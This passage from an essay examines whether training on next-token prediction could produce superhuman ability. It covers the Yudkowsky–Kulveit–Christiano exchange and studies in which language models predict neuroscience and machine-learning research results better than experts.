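3. Training finds the computation that they reward.
4. What training finds is general ability, rather than many narrow tricks.

Premise 1 is enough to show that the training task has no human ceiling, and *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* defends that premise. The other premises are about how networks learn from real text, and Yudkowsky's essay offers little evidence for them.

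### The exchange under Yudkowsky's essay

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied the day after the essay appeared. He agreed that predicting internet text doesn't limit a model to human intelligence, but thought parts of the reasoning were wrong. He objected most to the claim that GPT's task is harder than being a human.

Kulveit thinks that brains, among other things, predict their next sensory input. If there is no limit on accuracy, he considers this about as hard as predicting text, because either task would require understanding everything that can be understood about the observable universe. He mentions a friend who analysed data for the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant modelling the combined results of a huge number of particle collisions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly describes predictive coding, a theory of how the brain learns,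 as a very close but inexact analogue of next-token training.

If both tasks are unlimited, we can't tell from their difficulty which learner will end up smarter. Kulveit argues that this depends on the learners' limits and design, and that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what a loss function would reward. People would love to predict lottery numbers, for example, but the reward hasn't enabled anyone to do it. A limited mind spends its effort where that effort reduces prediction error most.

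He applies this to human errors. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to imitate the process that caused it. Imitation takes no more computation than the person used, so predicting these errors doesn't reward superhuman ability. Random errors, like lottery numbers, are hard to predict because the necessary information is missing.

Yudkowsky answered that he only meant that being an actual human is not enough to do GPT's task. Kulveit called this a type error, because one can't compare the difficulty of two tasks without saying how well each has to be done. People can't predict text as well as GPT-4, but GPT-4 can't do what a person does either, so neither fact shows which is smarter. Similarly, a phone can store a random number with 50,000 digits and its owner can't, but that doesn't make the phone smarter than its owner.

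Yudkowsky then said he was arguing only against the belief in a human ceiling, which Kulveit had rejected from the start. Kulveit still thought parts of the essay were a poor argument against it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example of a hard task that teaches nothing. In his version of rock paper scissors, a player sees an RSA-encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A trained player that wins a third of its games has only learned to guess.

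Distinguishing the three barriers settles part of this dispute. Hashes and products of large primes show that the task has no human ceiling, but they put practically no pressure on a model to improve, as Kulveit and Christiano's objections suggest. How well a model can predict "Mongo" depends on how much evidence the speaker has left online. The best support for Yudkowsky comes from examples such as the rap battle and the results section, where better inference or more computation can gradually lower the loss. How well models can learn to predict such text is an empirical question.

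### Predicting the results of research

Several teams have since tested versions of the results-section example. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote each abstract to change the main result, for example from "decreases" to "increases", and left the background and methods alone. Human experts then chose which version was real. For each language model, the team measured the average loss on both versions and counted the one with the lower loss as the model's choice.

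*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared how well specialists and a language model could predict which of two research ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas came from AI research papers, and one pair, for example, was two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. In each test pair, at least one idea was newer than the model's training data. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs about language models, spending an average of nine minutes on each pair. The model was GPT-4.1, further trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding earlier papers.

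| Test | Predictor | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience abstracts | 171 experts | 63.4 |
| Neuroscience abstracts | Only experts in the top 20% for expertise on the item | 66.2 |
| Neuroscience abstracts | Language models, average | 81.4 |
| AI research ideas, 45 pairs | Majority vote of five experts | 48.9 |
| AI research ideas, 45 pairs | Best expert on each topic | 60.0 |
| AI research ideas, 45 pairs | GPT-4.1 after further training, with paper search | 64.4 |

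The neuroscience result is the stronger of the two. Every model beat the experts' average. The models' accuracy fell sharply when Luo and colleagues showed them only the altered sentences from each abstract, so they must have relied heavily on the rest of the text. This eases the concern that they might have recognised the edits without predicting anything about neuroscience.

Luo and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts. If a model has a low loss on a text that an ordinary compression program can't shrink much, the model has probably memorised that text. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the abstracts didn't.

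The comparison on AI research used only 45 pairs. The system got 29 right, the experts' majority vote got 22, and the best experts, one per topic, got 27 in total. The system's two-pair lead over the best experts could easily be chance, although Wen and colleagues picked those experts using the same 45 pairs, which inflates the experts' score.

On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system scored 77%, while GPT-4.1 without the further training scored 51.9%. Wen and colleagues describe the lower figure as no better than guessing. But to be marked correct, a model had to give the same answer with the ideas in either order, so guessing at random each time would score only 25%. A consistent rule unrelated to the outcome could still score 50%.

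*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that further training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20.13% to 77.1%, higher than much larger models scored without such training. The initial 20% on a two-way choice probably reflects inconsistent or unusable answers more than bad judgement, so part of the gain may come from learning how to answer.

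In the most recent test, models had to predict the size of an effect. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 changes to machine learning programs across eight tasks, all proposed by language models. They ran the changed programs and compared the new scores with the predictions of five current models. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the score change correctly 82% of the time. The squared correlation (R²) between its predictions and the outcomes was 0.49. All five models underestimated large score changes. Bansal and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, so their figures don't show whether people would do better.

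These tests involve different barriers. A neuroscience result depends on measurements that aren't in the abstract's opening, so the models must have used partial evidence better than the experts did. In the machine learning test, anyone with the data could compute most of the missing answer by running the program. The prompt contained the program but not the full data, so the barrier was partly the amount of computation required and partly missing information.

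Bansal and colleagues varied both computation and context. Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its R² from 0.35 to 0.49, and GPT-6 Astra improved from 0.28 to 0.38. The two weakest models hardly changed. For the strongest models, then, part of the prediction error came from too little computation. Giving the models a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5, and most effects of changing the context were within the margin of error.

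### Whether these tokens carry enough weight

Training weights every token equally, so the tokens that superhuman ability would help predict may have little influence if they are rare. A model of limited size may then reach a lower loss by using its parameters for other predictions.

In a rough calculation from BrainBench, a predictor that is right 63.4% of the time, as the experts were, and always states that confidence loses an average of 0.95 bits on a choice between two results. At the models' 81.4%, it loses 0.69 bits, about a quarter of a bit less per abstract. For an abstract of 300 tokens, that difference is less than 0.001 bits per token. If abstracts made up a thousandth of the training text, it would lower the overall loss by less than a millionth of a bit per token. The Chinchilla formula predicts a reduction of about 0.03 bits per token from each doubling of computation, which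 is tens of thousands of times larger.

The models learned to forecast the results anyway, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Knowing how methods relate to results probably also helps a model predict the rest of each paper, textbooks, and news stories about research. If so, this knowledge affects the total loss much more than the calculation suggests. A method for factoring numbers, by contrast, has few other uses, so it does little to lower the loss on text that doesn't contain factors.

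Premise 2 therefore depends partly on premise 4. The more widely an ability applies, the more tokens it helps predict, and the less it matters that any one kind of token is rare.

### What training finds

A model can get better at predicting people by working out the subject for itself or by copying how people reason about it. Christiano illustrates the difference by comparing asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story with asking it to predict a person thinking through, step by step, what will happen next. If the model gives better answers in the second case, a significant part of its ability comes from imitating useful steps that people wrote down.

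He thought that models were better with the first request in some ways, because they have information about news stories that people don't, and better with the second in others. He expected a model to become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then. Kulveit was similarly unsure how much GPT-4 had discovered for itself and how much it had learned from methods implicit in human text, though he expected a mixture.

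The forecasting studies support both possibilities. The BrainBench models wrote no reasoning, and the abstracts that were difficult for them differed from those that were difficult for the experts. Difficulty correlated at only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. Luo and colleagues suspect that written reasoning wouldn't help with a task that requires combining many weak signals from different parts of neuroscience.

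Wen and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4.1. It reached 77.0% accuracy when trained to give the winner directly, but only 48.0% when trained on examples of its own written reasoning. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound because it came from a model that was close to guessing. The strongest models of 2026 do benefit from reasoning on the machine learning test, so poor reasoning may have caused the earlier failure.

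Training can also miss a feasible method that would lower the loss, as it did with the network that read products of five-digit primes backwards. Evidence that models learned to forecast neuroscience results therefore doesn't show that they will learn every feasible computation that would help them predict text.

### General ability or narrow skill

The forecasting results could come from a narrow skill. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* tested versions of GPT-2 trained only on neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022. On BrainBench, the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, matched the human experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them. Versions that read all their text backwards, letter by letter, did about as well.

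A network trained only on neuroscience papers is probably of little use for anything else, but it can still be superhuman at choosing between two results in its field. The learning method is still general, because the same design can learn to predict weather or proteins from suitable data.

There is some evidence that the skill transfers to related problems. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports useful accuracy on benchmarks outside language processing and on data that other researchers had collected. Wen and colleagues' system was right 63.6% of the time on 35 unpublished ideas, some from an AI system. But these are still forecasts of AI research. The improvement in mathematics after practice at predicting web text is evidence of wider transfer, but those models weren't superhuman.

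Wen and colleagues also gave the same further training to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, but its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better in general and knows more recent research. If they are right about the reasoning, GPT-4.1's general ability helped it learn this skill, but that wouldn't show that predicting text had made the general ability superhuman.

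Current models are still uneven. GPT-6 Astra's R² in the machine learning test was 0.81 on one tabular data task and 0.02 on a leaf classification task. Each task had only about 34 usable ideas, so some of the variation is probably chance, but the range is wide enough to suggest that the model's judgement about experiments depends heavily on the subject.

Kulveit suggested in 2023 that GPT-4 was superhuman in breadth, because it had to model the writing of all humanity, which is too much for one person. He guessed that humanity as a whole would probably predict text significantly better than GPT-4 if each person studied one other person in depth and read everything they had written. A model could therefore have the lowest average loss of any single predictor and still understand each subject less well than its specialists do.

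We can't tell from the strongest models of 2026 whether next-token prediction alone produces superhuman general ability, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning. That training can reward a correct proof or a working program whether or not it resembles anything a person wrote. The five models in Bansal and colleagues' test are finished products, and the main results use their highest reasoning settings. If one of them outperforms every person at some task, the ability may come from reinforcement learning, text prediction or both.

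On BrainBench, base models, which have only learned to predict text, did better than versions tuned for conversation, so the later training can't explain why the models beat the experts.
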